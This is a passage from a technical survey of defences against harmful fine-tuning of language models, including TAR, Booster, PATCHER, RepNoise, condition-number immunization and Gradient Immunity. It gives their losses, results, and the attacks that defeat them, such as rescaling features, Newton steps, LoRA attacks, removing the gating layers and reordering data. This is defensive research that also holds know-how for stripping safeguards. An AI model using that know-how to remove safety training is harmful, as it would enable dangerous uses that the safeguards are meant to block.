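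SOPHON simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning with random learning rates and batch sizes, and adds up the defender's loss at every step. It alternates this with ordinary training on the original task and uses first-order gradients. In the main test, Deng and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten simple categories and tried to prevent it from being fine-tuned for CIFAR-10, which has a different set of ten. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the protected model's accuracy was between 10.4% and 15.2%; random guessing would score 10%. The unprotected model reached about 85% when the attacker trained all its weights. The protection lowered accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%.

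A model trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights reached 62.7%. Deng and colleagues treat this as the attacker's worst case, since anyone can discard the released weights and start again. So the protection lowers what an attacker can get from about 85% to about 63%. The further fall to 15% shows only that the released weights had become a worse starting point than random ones. Starting again would take far more compute for a large language model than for a small image classifier, which makes the same approach more attractive for language models if it works.

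### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues tried adapting MLAC and SOPHON to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights. Their version of SOPHON destroyed the model's general knowledge before any attack. With their version of MLAC, the model scored 49.1% on the general test, but attacks still raised its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 50.6% on average. Their own method, TAR, uses a different score and starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning.

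The unlearning phase trains the model's internal activations on dangerous texts towards fixed random vectors, one for each word fragment. The second phase is the nested loop, with the objective

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $a$ is an attack drawn from the defender's set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the attacked model's score on unsafe examples. The retain loss $L_{\text{retain}}$ combines prediction error on ordinary text with a penalty for moving the activations on that text away from the values they had after the first phase.

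For biosecurity, the set contained six attacks, each combining one of three arrangements of training data with one of two learning rates. Each attack lasted 64 steps, and the outer loop ran for 750 steps. A 64-step attack also contains shorter attacks, so Tamirisa and colleagues scored the copy at intervals, for example every four steps, and used all the scores.

#### Why entropy replaced cross-entropy

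When Tamirisa and colleagues used the negative of the attacker's loss as the score, with a cap to prevent divergence, the model learned to make that loss very large for the first few steps of the attack. The loss at later steps stayed low, so the attacker recovered almost at once. They wanted a loss that would stay high throughout the attack, so they changed the score to negative entropy. The entropy of the model's prediction for the next word fragment is

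$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of fragment $i$. It is highest when the model considers every fragment equally likely, and for Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 fragments the maximum is about 11.76. Maximising entropy is a more specific goal than maximising error. A model can be extremely wrong by putting nearly all its probability on one wrong answer, and the loss then has a steep slope for the attacker to follow. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a harmful loss of 11.76 whatever the correct answer is, so the target has a ceiling.

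With the new score, the harmful loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack, and it also stayed high in attacks much longer than those simulated in training. In one 1,000-step attack on the biology version, the loss never fell below 7 and stopped falling after about 200 steps. On a model protected by LLMU, an unlearning method without a nested loop, the same attack needed fewer than 20 steps to lower the loss to the level where the knowledge returns.

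#### Results on dangerous knowledge

The researchers attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the chemistry and cybersecurity models in 24. The table gives the average accuracy on the matching WMDP questions, alongside the results for RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations towards random vectors.

| Subject | Undefended | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
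|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The attacks restored most of the knowledge that RMU had removed but little of what TAR had removed. The comparison is clearest in biosecurity, because the undefended model scored much higher there than in the other two subjects, where it was only about 22 percentage points above guessing.

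TAR's nested loop accounts for nearly all of this resistance. With the unlearning phase alone, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 27.3% before the attacks to 61.6% after them. With the loop alone, it fell from 47.3% to 35.5%. Unlearning mainly makes the model safer at release. The attacks were meant to restore knowledge, so the drop with the loop alone probably reflects the general collapse of TAR models under attack.

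How well TAR generalises depends on which attacks the defender simulates. An early version failed against attacks that combined a phase of ordinary training with a phase on dangerous texts. Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this kind to the simulated set. Accuracy averaged over two 500-step attacks of the same kind then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They saw this as evidence that a defender can patch weaknesses as they appear. However, patching works only before release and only for attacks that someone has thought of. All the simulated attacks trained the full set of weights, which may be why LoRA attacks still worked.

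The length of the simulated attack also matters. In an experiment with simulations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer simulations kept the harmful loss higher and for longer during a 1,000-step attack, but it eventually dropped in every case. This is consistent with the two-weight model, although the real delay was much longer than the simulation.

The first release of TAR looked stronger than it was because a software fault made the test attacks repeat data orders from the defender's training. Tamirisa and colleagues found the fault after Qi and colleagues changed the order of the training data and got different results. In the corrected tests, the loss on harmful data stayed high for 500 steps regardless of data order, but results varied at 1,000 steps. Independent testers also found several attacks that defeat TAR.

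#### Results on refusals

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. The attacked model should give a coherent refusal, so high entropy would be the wrong goal here. Tamirisa and colleagues instead used the loss from direct preference optimisation, a training method that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The simulated attacker trains a copy of the model on harmful answers, and the loss is low if the copy still favours refusals.

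They then fine-tuned the model on 541 harmful conversations in five ways and tested it with jailbreaks. On average, 63.9% of the jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR had also made the model easier to jailbreak before any fine-tuning, with a success rate of 31.4% instead of 14.7%.

Part of the explanation may be that this score doesn't require the loss on harmful answers to stay flat, as Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge. The score compares two answers, so the model can keep preferring refusals in the simulation while a longer attack steadily makes the harmful answers more likely. The model also keeps the knowledge it needs to answer harmful requests.

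### One simulated step

Booster simulates only one step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, designed it for hosted fine-tuning services. In the notation used here, the loss is

$$L_s(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(L_h(\theta) - L_h(\theta')\big), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_h(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L_h(\theta) \rVert}$$

The model $\theta'$ is the result of a harmful step of fixed length $\rho$. The bracket is the amount by which this step lowers the harmful loss. The exact gradient again contains a Hessian, which Huang and colleagues drop, leaving the update

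$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \gamma\,\Big(\nabla L_s(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(\nabla L_h(\theta) - \nabla L_h(\theta')\big)\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the defender's learning rate. Each update needs three gradients: one on refusals, one on unsafe examples, and one on the same unsafe examples after the simulated step.

For a small $\rho$, the attacker's progress is about $\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_h(\theta)\rVert$, so Booster is close to a direct penalty on the steepness of the harmful loss. Dropping the Hessian matters less here than in the simpler look-ahead term. The difference between the two harmful gradients measures how the slope changes along the attacker's path, and because the simulated step has a fixed length, the omitted Hessian term is small when $\rho$ is small.

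In the two-weight model with $\rho = 0.2$, the simulated step lowers the harmful loss by 0.32 from the steep start and by about 0.02 from the flat one, so Booster's penalty is also smaller at the flat start. The penalty would be just as small for a model that was already harmful, because its harmful loss would have little further to fall. The safety loss $L_s$ has to prevent that outcome.

Huang and colleagues based the method on an experiment in which they fine-tuned a safe Llama-2-7B on harmful answers and, separately, on a harmless task, classifying film reviews. Fine-tuning on harmful answers quickly lowered the model's loss on harmful examples, including ones it had not seen, while fine-tuning on film reviews raised that loss slightly. They concluded that gradient steps on harmful data break safety training, and that a defence should make those steps lower that loss by less.

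In Booster's main tests, the attack was mild: the customer's data consisted of about 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. With Booster, the average share of unsafe answers was up to 17.26% lower than with Vaccine and up to 20.08% lower than with RepNoise, while accuracy on the customer's task was similar. The experiments cover Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B. Booster failed against the full-strength attack that Hossain and colleagues used later.

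*Antibody* (2026) adds a requirement about the model that comes out of the simulated step. Its loss before release is

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda_t\,L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{refusal}}\,L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta')$$

The term $L_{\text{sharp}}$ pushes the model toward a flat region, where harmful examples produce small gradients. The last term trains the model to give a general refusal even after a harmful step has moved it to $\theta'$.

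In Antibody's second stage, the provider weights each of the customer's examples during fine-tuning so that harmful ones contribute less to each update. Only the first stage can protect open weights, because the second works only when the provider runs the fine-tuning.

### Cheaper ways to simulate longer attacks

A one-step simulation is cheap but says little about a long attack, while TAR runs 64 attack steps for every step of the outer loop. AntiDote, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, replaces the inner loop with a second neural network that learns to produce harmful LoRA matrices directly. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, this network takes the model's internal activations as input. In outline, the two networks train against each other:

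$$\min_\theta\ \max_\psi\ L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta_\psi)$$

Here $\psi$ denotes the attacking network's weights and $\delta_\psi$ the change it makes to the model. Training alternates between the attacking network and the defended model, so the attacks adapt to the defended model. Once trained, the attacking network can produce a large change without running a fine-tuning attack step by step. However, the defended model is trained only against changes in the form of LoRA matrices, and a real attacker can make other kinds of changes.

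PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, still runs a real inner loop but uses each attack many times. The defender fine-tunes a copy on unsafe examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. For the next 1,000 steps, the defender trains the original to refuse both with and without this change:

$$\alpha\,L_s(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\,L_s(\theta)$$

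The defender then runs a new attack on the updated model and repeats the cycle, 15 times in all. The simulation takes up a small part of the training, with 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 defence steps. However, $\delta$ gradually goes out of date as the model changes. The theory predicts that this adds only a small error when the learning rate is low. In the experiments, using each attack for 500 steps worked about as well as using it for 200, but 1,000 steps gave noticeably weaker protection.

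The main tests trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the PATCHER model gave fully harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, compared with 56.0% for ordinary refusal training and 57.4% for Booster. TAR did worse than no special defence. Simulating 50 attack steps gave PATCHER little protection. Increasing this to 300 helped a great deal, but the gains then levelled off.

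That attack and the simulated attacks used harmful examples from different parts of the same collection. When the harmful examples came from an unrelated collection, PATCHER's rate on the same prompts rose to 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary refusal training.

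## Losses built on the model's features of unsafe examples

Look-ahead losses mostly measure the effect of a simulated attack through the resulting model's predictions. Other methods act on the model's features, the vectors of internal activations it computes before making a prediction. TAR does this in its unlearning phase to prepare for the nested loop. The three methods described here use changing or shielding the features as their main defence.

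### What the features contribute to an attack

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or word fragments) and represent each token by a vector. In Llama-2-7B, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer uses the text so far to compute a change to the vector, then adds that change. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

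Gradient descent uses these features directly. Suppose part of a layer multiplies a feature vector $h$ by a weight matrix $A$, giving $z = Ah$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. The gradient for the matrix is then

$$\nabla_A L = \delta\,h^\top$$

Each weight update is the product of the incoming feature $h$ and the backpropagated error signal $\delta$. A defender can therefore interfere with harmful fine-tuning by changing $h$ for unsafe examples or by keeping $\delta$ from reaching the weights.

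Training only the outputs can leave the useful structure in $h$ intact, so an attacker only has to reconnect it. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, looked for evidence of this by training a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the average features at each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The probe was trained on 15,000 question-answer pairs, half of them unsafe, to tell the safe pairs from the unsafe ones. It did no better after harmful fine-tuning than before, even though the model now wrote harmful answers, so the attack had apparently reused information already in the features.

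### RepNoise

The same researchers designed RepNoise to destroy that structure. It needs paired data, with a harmful answer and a safe answer to each dangerous question. They used 10,000 such pairs from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers covering 14 types of harm, and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the safe answers. The loss is

$$L_{\text{stab}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,L_{\text{ascent}}$$

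- $L_{\text{stab}}$ is the ordinary prediction error on the safe answers. It is there to preserve refusals and general ability.
- $L_{\text{ascent}}$ is the logarithm of the prediction error on the harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training raise it. RepNoise computes the error at every layer, by applying the output matrix to that layer's features, and averages over the layers. Without the logarithm, this term could swamp the others.
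- $L_{\text{noise}}$ measures how much the features of the harmful answers differ from random noise, again averaged over the layers.

The last two terms skip the tokens of the question, because the model has to understand a dangerous question in order to refuse it.

To measure the difference from noise, RepNoise uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of vectors:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(n, n')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z, n)]$$

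Here $z$ and $z'$ are features of harmful answers, $n$ and $n'$ are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and $k$ is a similarity score near 1 for vectors close together and near 0 for vectors far apart. The result is zero when the features and the random draws have the same distribution.

#### The information argument

Rosati and colleagues justify the noise term with information theory. Let $X$ be the harmful text going into the model, $Z$ its features and $Y$ the model's output. The mutual information $I(X; Z)$ is the amount by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If the output depends on the input only through the features, the data processing inequality says that

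$$I(X; Y) \le I(X; Z)$$

so a model whose features carry no information about harmful text can't produce output that depends on it. Raising the harmful loss alone does not achieve this, because it can break the link between the features and the output while the features stay informative.

To show that reducing $I(X; Z)$ makes a model resist harmful fine-tuning, the paper links information to the difficulty of training through a formula for the probability that gradient descent moves from the released weights $\theta_0$ to weights $\theta^*$ with a low harmful loss. In the paper's simplified version, this probability is the product of $e^{-[L_h(\theta^*) - L_h(\theta_0)]}$ and a second factor, reachability, which sums over possible training paths. The paper's theorem states that the weights that minimise $I(X; Z)$ also minimise this probability.

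The proof relies on strong premises, so the theorem is better read as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee. The proof leaves out the randomness of training and treats the divergence of the gradients as constant along every path. It also assumes that less information means a higher harmful loss, that a higher loss means larger gradients, and that larger gradients make the target harder to reach. But in ordinary gradient descent, larger gradients make the loss fall faster. The first factor is also a problem because, as written, it grows when the starting loss rises, which would make a successful attack more likely. And the one-weight model that predicts $Y = X$, described earlier, starts with no information yet learns the task in one step.

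A low noise loss also doesn't guarantee that the features of each harmful text look like noise whatever the text is, which the argument requires. The maximum mean discrepancy compares only the pooled features of many texts with a set of noise vectors. If each text had its own fixed vector, and these vectors together resembled draws from a normal distribution, the noise loss would be close to zero even though the features identified each text perfectly.

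#### Results

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers from BeaverTails, using 1,000 or 10,000 examples and three learning rates. A classifier then scored the harmfulness of the model's answers to new dangerous questions on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives scores for the mildest and strongest of these fine-tuning attacks.

| Training before the attack | Before attack | Mildest attack | Strongest attack |
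|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Raising the harmful loss | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Raising the harmful loss while keeping the safe loss low | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

RepNoise kept the score at or below 0.13 in all six attacks. It lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 46% to 45%. The defended model learned five harmless tasks as well as the original did, including the video-game task that the group's earlier immunized model could not learn. The clearest side effect was that the share of full answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 88% to 71%.

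RepNoise needed both its noise term and its ascent term. Without the noise term, the strongest attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.71. Without the ascent term, even the mildest attack raised it to 0.77, which is worse than for the original model. RepNoise also seems to depend on earlier refusal training. On the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no such training, it lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.08, but an attack with 10,000 examples then raised it to 0.63.

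#### Does RepNoise remove information?

Rosati and colleagues attribute the resistance to RepNoise removing harmful information throughout the network. When they read off predictions at each layer, they found that RepNoise had made harmful answers less likely fairly evenly across layers, while a defence that only raised the loss on harmful examples had done so mainly near the last layer. They also found that freezing the first ten layers during RepNoise training eliminated the protection, while freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference.

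Freezing only the last layer unexpectedly let an attack with 10,000 examples reach a score of 0.67, compared with 0.13 for freezing layers 20 to 31, which appear to include the last layer. Chance differences between training runs may explain this, because RepNoise is very sensitive to its settings. Changing the random seed for the defender's training raised the score after the strongest attack from about 0.12 to 0.75, and a second epoch of defence training raised it to 0.78.

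The probe experiments are a bigger problem for the explanation. In a version of RepNoise trained with $\beta = 4$, the probe was significantly worse at recognising unsafe text, as the explanation predicts. In the version used for the main results, with $\beta = 0.001$, the probe's average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than in the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet this second version resisted far better, scoring 0.12 after the strongest attack, compared with 0.65 for the version with more information removed.

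This kind of probe measures only whether harmful text can be identified from the model's features, and a model could lose the ability to write such text while still recognising it. Still, the experiment gives little evidence that removing information caused the resistance. Rosati and colleagues themselves suggest that the main version may have reached a favourable point in the loss landscape.

Rosati and colleagues reported that more training or a higher learning rate could defeat RepNoise. Qi and colleagues later broke the released model with the original attacks, changing only the order of the data.

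### Making the harmful task badly conditioned

RepNoise is meant to make the features of unsafe examples useless. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* leaves them just as informative but arranges them so that gradient descent learns slowly from them. Its theory covers a simple attack in which the attacker freezes the features and trains only a linear layer on top.

#### The Hessian of a linear layer

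Let $X$ be a matrix with one harmful input per row. A linear feature extractor $\theta$ turns it into the feature matrix $F = X\theta$. The attacker looks for weights $w$ that predict the targets $y$, with the loss

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Fw - y \rVert^2$$

Differentiating once gives the gradient $F^\top(Fw - y)$. Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature:

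$$H = F^\top F = \theta^\top X^\top X\,\theta = \theta^\top K \theta$$

where $K = X^\top X$ describes how the harmful inputs vary and overlap. The targets have dropped out. A defender therefore needs only the harmful inputs, and whatever the method does to the curvature applies to every way of labelling them.

#### From 9 steps to 920

The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest singular value of the Hessian divided by the smallest, or the steepest curvature divided by the gentlest. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the best weights by $1 - \eta\sigma$. The learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress slow along the gentlest. The best fixed choice, $\eta = 2/(\sigma_{\max} + \sigma_{\min})$, shrinks the error equally fast in both. Each step then multiplies it by a factor of size

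$$\frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}$$

With a condition number of 4, each step multiplies the error by $3/5$, and since $0.6^9 \approx 0.01$, about 9 steps cut the error a hundredfold. With a condition number of 400, the factor is $399/401$, or about 0.995, and the same reduction takes about 920 steps. For large condition numbers, the number of steps is roughly 2.3 times the condition number, so doubling the condition number roughly doubles the steps the attacker needs.

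#### Keeping ordinary tasks easy

Making all features badly conditioned would slow every user. The defender therefore trains $\theta$ with three terms, one of which is the ordinary loss on the original task. The other two act on the Hessians $H_H$ of the harmful task and $H_P$ of the original one:

$$R_{\text{ill}}(H_H) = \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2}\overline{\sigma^2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_{\min}^2}, \qquad R_{\text{well}}(H_P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_{\max}^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\overline{\sigma^2}$$

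Here $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average of the matrix's squared singular values. Lowering $R_{\text{ill}}$ pushes the smallest singular value away from the rest, while lowering $R_{\text{well}}$ pulls the largest towards the rest. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, a small enough step on $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone raises the harmful condition number, and a small enough step on $R_{\text{well}}$ alone lowers the other condition number. They have no such guarantee when both terms are combined with the ordinary loss.

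How far the two condition numbers can separate depends on the data. Compare how strongly the harmful inputs and the ordinary inputs vary along each direction $u$, using the ratio $u^\top K_H u / u^\top K_P u$, and call its extremes $\mu_{\max}$ and $\mu_{\min}$. For any invertible $\theta$,

$$\kappa_H \le \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\mu_{\min}}\,\kappa_P$$

because the harmful curvature in any direction is always between $\mu_{\min}$ and $\mu_{\max}$ times the ordinary curvature. If both kinds of input vary in the same way, the ratio is constant and the condition numbers are equal whatever the defender does. This is discouraging for a language model that should learn to explain chemistry but not chemical weapons, if the two kinds of text have similar features.

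#### Results

The first experiment used data on house sales. Predicting the sale price stood in for the harmful task, and predicting the plot size was the original task. Training with the full method multiplied the condition number for the price task by about 19 and that for the plot-size task by 0.05. With $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone, the condition number for the price task rose 90-fold, but that for the plot-size task also rose 72-fold. In tests on handwritten digits, the harmful task was recognising one digit and the original task was recognising another. The full method separated the two condition numbers for all 90 pairs of digits.

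The effects were less consistent on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The harmful task was to recognise car models or the country where a photograph was taken. For ResNet18, an older image classifier, the harmful condition number rose only 2.4-fold for cars and 3.3-fold for countries, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4% for cars and 65.0% for countries. A vision transformer did better. Its harmful condition number rose 7.9-fold for cars and 20.9-fold for countries, and its ImageNet accuracy rose slightly. In both networks, the attacker trained only a linear layer. An attacker who also retrained the features could change the condition number.

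#### Why rescaling defeats it

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features of equal size, so the condition number is 1. The defender multiplies the first by 20. The curvatures become 400 and 1, and gradient descent needs 920 steps. But an attacker who divides the first feature by 20 recovers the original problem and can solve it in one step.

The same trick works when the features are correlated. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian:

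$$w_{\text{new}} = w - H^{-1}F^\top(Fw - y)$$

Newton's method takes large steps where the curvature is gentle and small steps where it is steep. For a linear layer with squared error, it reaches the best weights in one step, whatever the condition number. Standard software for fitting linear models does something equivalent. Extremely bad conditioning can cause rounding errors, but a condition number of 400 is harmless. The defence therefore slows gradient descent on a problem that other algorithms can solve in one step.

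Whole language models are too large for an exact Newton step, so slowing gradient descent might still be worthwhile for them, within the limit Rosati and colleagues proved for informed attackers.

#### Adding a plateau

Even plain gradient descent can converge quickly when the conditioning is bad. The 920 steps are for the worst case, in which some of the error lies along the direction of lowest curvature. If all of the error lay along the direction of highest curvature, one step with $\eta = 1/400$ would remove it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that slow convergence requires both a large condition number and a small harmful gradient.

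The BECON method extends the idea to language models, but acts on gradients instead of separating out the features. One term is a version of Booster's penalty that gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most. To raise the condition number, BECON splits each batch of unsafe examples into small groups and computes a gradient for each. It then lowers the smallest squared gradient length and raises the largest, because their ratio estimates the spread in curvature and takes little compute.

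They compared the parts on Llama-2-7B, in a simulated hosted service where a fifth of the customer's 1,000 examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. After ordinary refusal training, 23.9% of answers to malicious prompts were harmful. The condition-number terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%. The condition-number terms helped mostly when added to the plateau term, which keeps the harmful loss flat.

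### Gradient Immunity

Both of these methods change the features. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) leaves them unchanged and tries to stop the error signal from reaching the weights that produce them. Its defence is a fixed layer placed after the last transformer layer, so it adds no term to the training loss.

#### The layer

Let $h$ be the feature vector of one token, written as a row. The layer computes

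$$O(h) = (hWh^\top)\,h$$

The bracket is a single number, so the layer stretches or shrinks $h$ without changing its direction. Huang and colleagues call it a cubic layer because $h$ appears three times.

The defender chooses $W$ by collecting the features of harmful answers and finding their common null space, which contains every direction at right angles to all of them. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this space, then $W = VV^\top$ and $hW = 0$ for every harmful feature in the collection. With $G$ as the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient passed back to the earlier layers is

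$$(Gh^\top)\,hW + (hG^\top)\,hW + (hWh^\top)\,G$$

Every term contains $hW$, so the whole gradient vanishes for those features.

Suppose the features are two-dimensional and all harmful features point along the first axis. The null space is then the second axis, and $W$ keeps only the second coordinate. For an ordinary feature $(3, 4)$, the bracket is 16 and the output is $(48, 64)$. For a harmful feature $(5, 0)$, the bracket is zero, so both the output and the gradient are zero.

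#### Restoring the output

A model whose features shrank to zero could not write anything, including a refusal. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second fixed layer, the inverse adapter, which undoes the stretching:

$$h = O\,\big(OWO^\top\big)^{-1/3}$$

For $(48, 64)$, the bracketed term is $64^2 = 4{,}096$, whose cube root is 16, and dividing by 16 gives back $(3, 4)$. The formula fails when a harmful feature's output is exactly zero. In practice, the method uses directions in which the harmful features are very small but not zero, so the inverse exists. On 500 harmless test inputs, the restored model's most likely next token always matched the original's.

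The adapter creates a difficulty for the mathematics of the cubic layer. Wherever the inverse works, the two layers together turn $h$ into $h$, so by the chain rule they also pass the gradient back unchanged. The adapter magnifies the gradient by exactly as much as the cubic layer shrinks it. In the experiments, an explicit gate does the blocking. It computes the ratio

$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

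and sets the gradient to zero whenever $r(h)$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$. The null space supplies the measure of how much an example resembles the harmful collection, and the gate acts on it.

#### Results and the protected part

Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful questions and answers. The attacker fine-tuned the last five transformer layers. Without a defence, this raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 1–7% to 21.5–78%. With the gate, the share did not change in any of the six combinations of model and dataset.

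This result was close to guaranteed, because the defender had set the threshold high enough to block every harmful example in a reference set that covered the attacker's training data. For two of the three datasets, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that the defender had used to build $W$. If the examples produce no gradient, the model cannot learn from them. The experiment confirms that the gate works as designed but does not test whether an attacker could find examples that get through.

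Blocking every harmful example on BeaverTails also meant blocking 21% of the safe examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama. On the other two datasets, every safe example passed.

Huang and colleagues also assume that users can retrain most of the released model's weights but cannot delete, bypass, replace or retrain the cubic layer or the adapter. Encrypting these two parts or merging them with neighbouring computations might protect them.

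That excludes much of what makes open weights hard to defend. The two fixed layers leave the model's output unchanged, so an attacker could remove both without making the model less capable. The gate is a rule for computing gradients, and an attacker would compute those with their own software during training. Merging the adapter with another transformer layer might make removal harder, but the researchers describe their attempt as a preliminary check of feasibility. For now, the method suits hosted services better than open weights.

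### From the defender's examples to new ones

An attacker will rarely use exactly the examples that the defender collected. A loss built on features may still protect against other unsafe examples, because a model tends to give similar texts similar features, so a change made for one text should also affect texts like it.

RepNoise has the most extensive evidence. Its main tests used the same examples for defence and attack, but withholding the attacker's examples from the defender made little difference as long as they came from BeaverTails. When the researchers left five types of harm, including violent content and breaches of privacy, out of the defence examples and attacked with those types, harmfulness stayed at or below 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 without the defence. The defender needed a large sample, since most of the attacks succeeded when it had only 1,000 pairs.

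The protection did not carry over to another source, even for the same kind of task, until the defender trained on examples from that source. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful questions whose wording and categories differ somewhat from those in BeaverTails. An attack with 100 HEx-PHI questions raised the harmfulness score of a model defended on BeaverTails to 0.74, while the same attack with 100 BeaverTails questions reached only 0.06. Further RepNoise training on the other 230 HEx-PHI questions reduced the score under the HEx-PHI attack to 0.01.

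Protection transferred even less well between different kinds of task. A defence built on BeaverTails gave almost no protection against training the model to continue toxic text. After the mildest such attack, the defended model was more toxic than the original, at 0.63 compared with 0.40.

This pattern suggests that the features RepNoise changes belong partly to a dataset's style and subject matter, and not to harmfulness in general.

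Mathematically, condition-number immunization covers any new labels for the same inputs, and other inputs that vary in the same way, but it isn't guaranteed to cover inputs that vary differently. In the example with two features, multiplying the first by 20 raised the condition number from 1 to 400. If the second feature in another harmful dataset already varies 20 times as much as the first, the same change lowers that dataset's condition number from 400 to 1, so protecting against one harmful task makes another much easier to learn. The published tests could not detect this because they measured conditioning on the harmful dataset used to build the defence. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that BECON may protect less well against harmful behaviour unlike its training examples.

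In Gradient Immunity, harmful examples that weren't used to build the null space still tended to have lower ratios than safe ones, so a higher threshold blocks more of them, but it also blocks more safe examples. As the defender adds examples, fewer directions remain at right angles to them all, and an exact null space existed for only 13 to 91 examples, depending on the model and dataset. An approximate null space can cover more examples. In a test on Qwen3-14B that aimed to block 95% of harmful examples, it let every safe example through when built from 200 harmful ones, but only a little over 60% when built from 500.

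A gate that covers harmful examples well at release can lose that coverage during later training, as Zloczower and colleagues argue of defences in general. In Gradient Immunity, the gate's matrix stays fixed while the layers before it change, so training on any example that gets through changes the features of all the others. Huang and colleagues fixed the threshold and continued training Qwen3-14B on data unlike their reference set. The gate still blocked every harmful reference example with small updates, but none with the largest updates.

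## Losses that keep refusals stable under small changes to the model

Fine-tuning may break a model's refusals through the same shifts in features that weaken Gradient Immunity's gate. Robust-basin losses train the model to keep refusing when its features or weights change slightly. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) suggests that ordinary refusal training may not be enough. Adding random noise to the weights or activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or storing them with less numerical precision, was enough to make harmful requests more likely to succeed.

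### The worst small change

When the defender prepares for changes to the weights, the loss has the form

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L_s(\theta + \delta)\Big] + L_c(\theta)$$

The inner part looks for the change $\delta$, of length at most $\rho$, that most damages the model's refusals. The outer part trains the model to refuse despite that change.

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and a safety loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,\theta^2$, where $c$ is the curvature. At $\theta = 0$ the loss is zero for any $c$, so ordinary refusal training does not favour low curvature. The worst loss within $\rho = 0.1$ of that point is 0.5 if $c = 100$ and 0.005 if $c = 1$, so the min-max loss favours the flatter model. An attacker then has to move the weight by 1 instead of 0.1 to raise the safety loss to 0.5, but the attack is still possible.

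Nobody can search every direction in a space with billions of dimensions, so the defender treats the loss near $\theta$ as a straight slope. The worst change then points directly uphill:

$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_s(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_s(\theta)\rVert}, \qquad L_s(\theta + \delta^*) \approx L_s(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla L_s(\theta)\rVert$$

The second expression shows that the method roughly penalises the steepness of the safety loss, whereas Booster penalises the steepness of the harmful loss. Researchers first developed the procedure, called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), to help models perform better on new data.

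### One training step of Vaccine

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, applied this idea to activations. They designed the method for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. One training step goes as follows:

1. The defender runs a batch of dangerous prompts and refusals through the model and computes the gradient of the safety loss with respect to the activations $e_l$ at each layer $l$.
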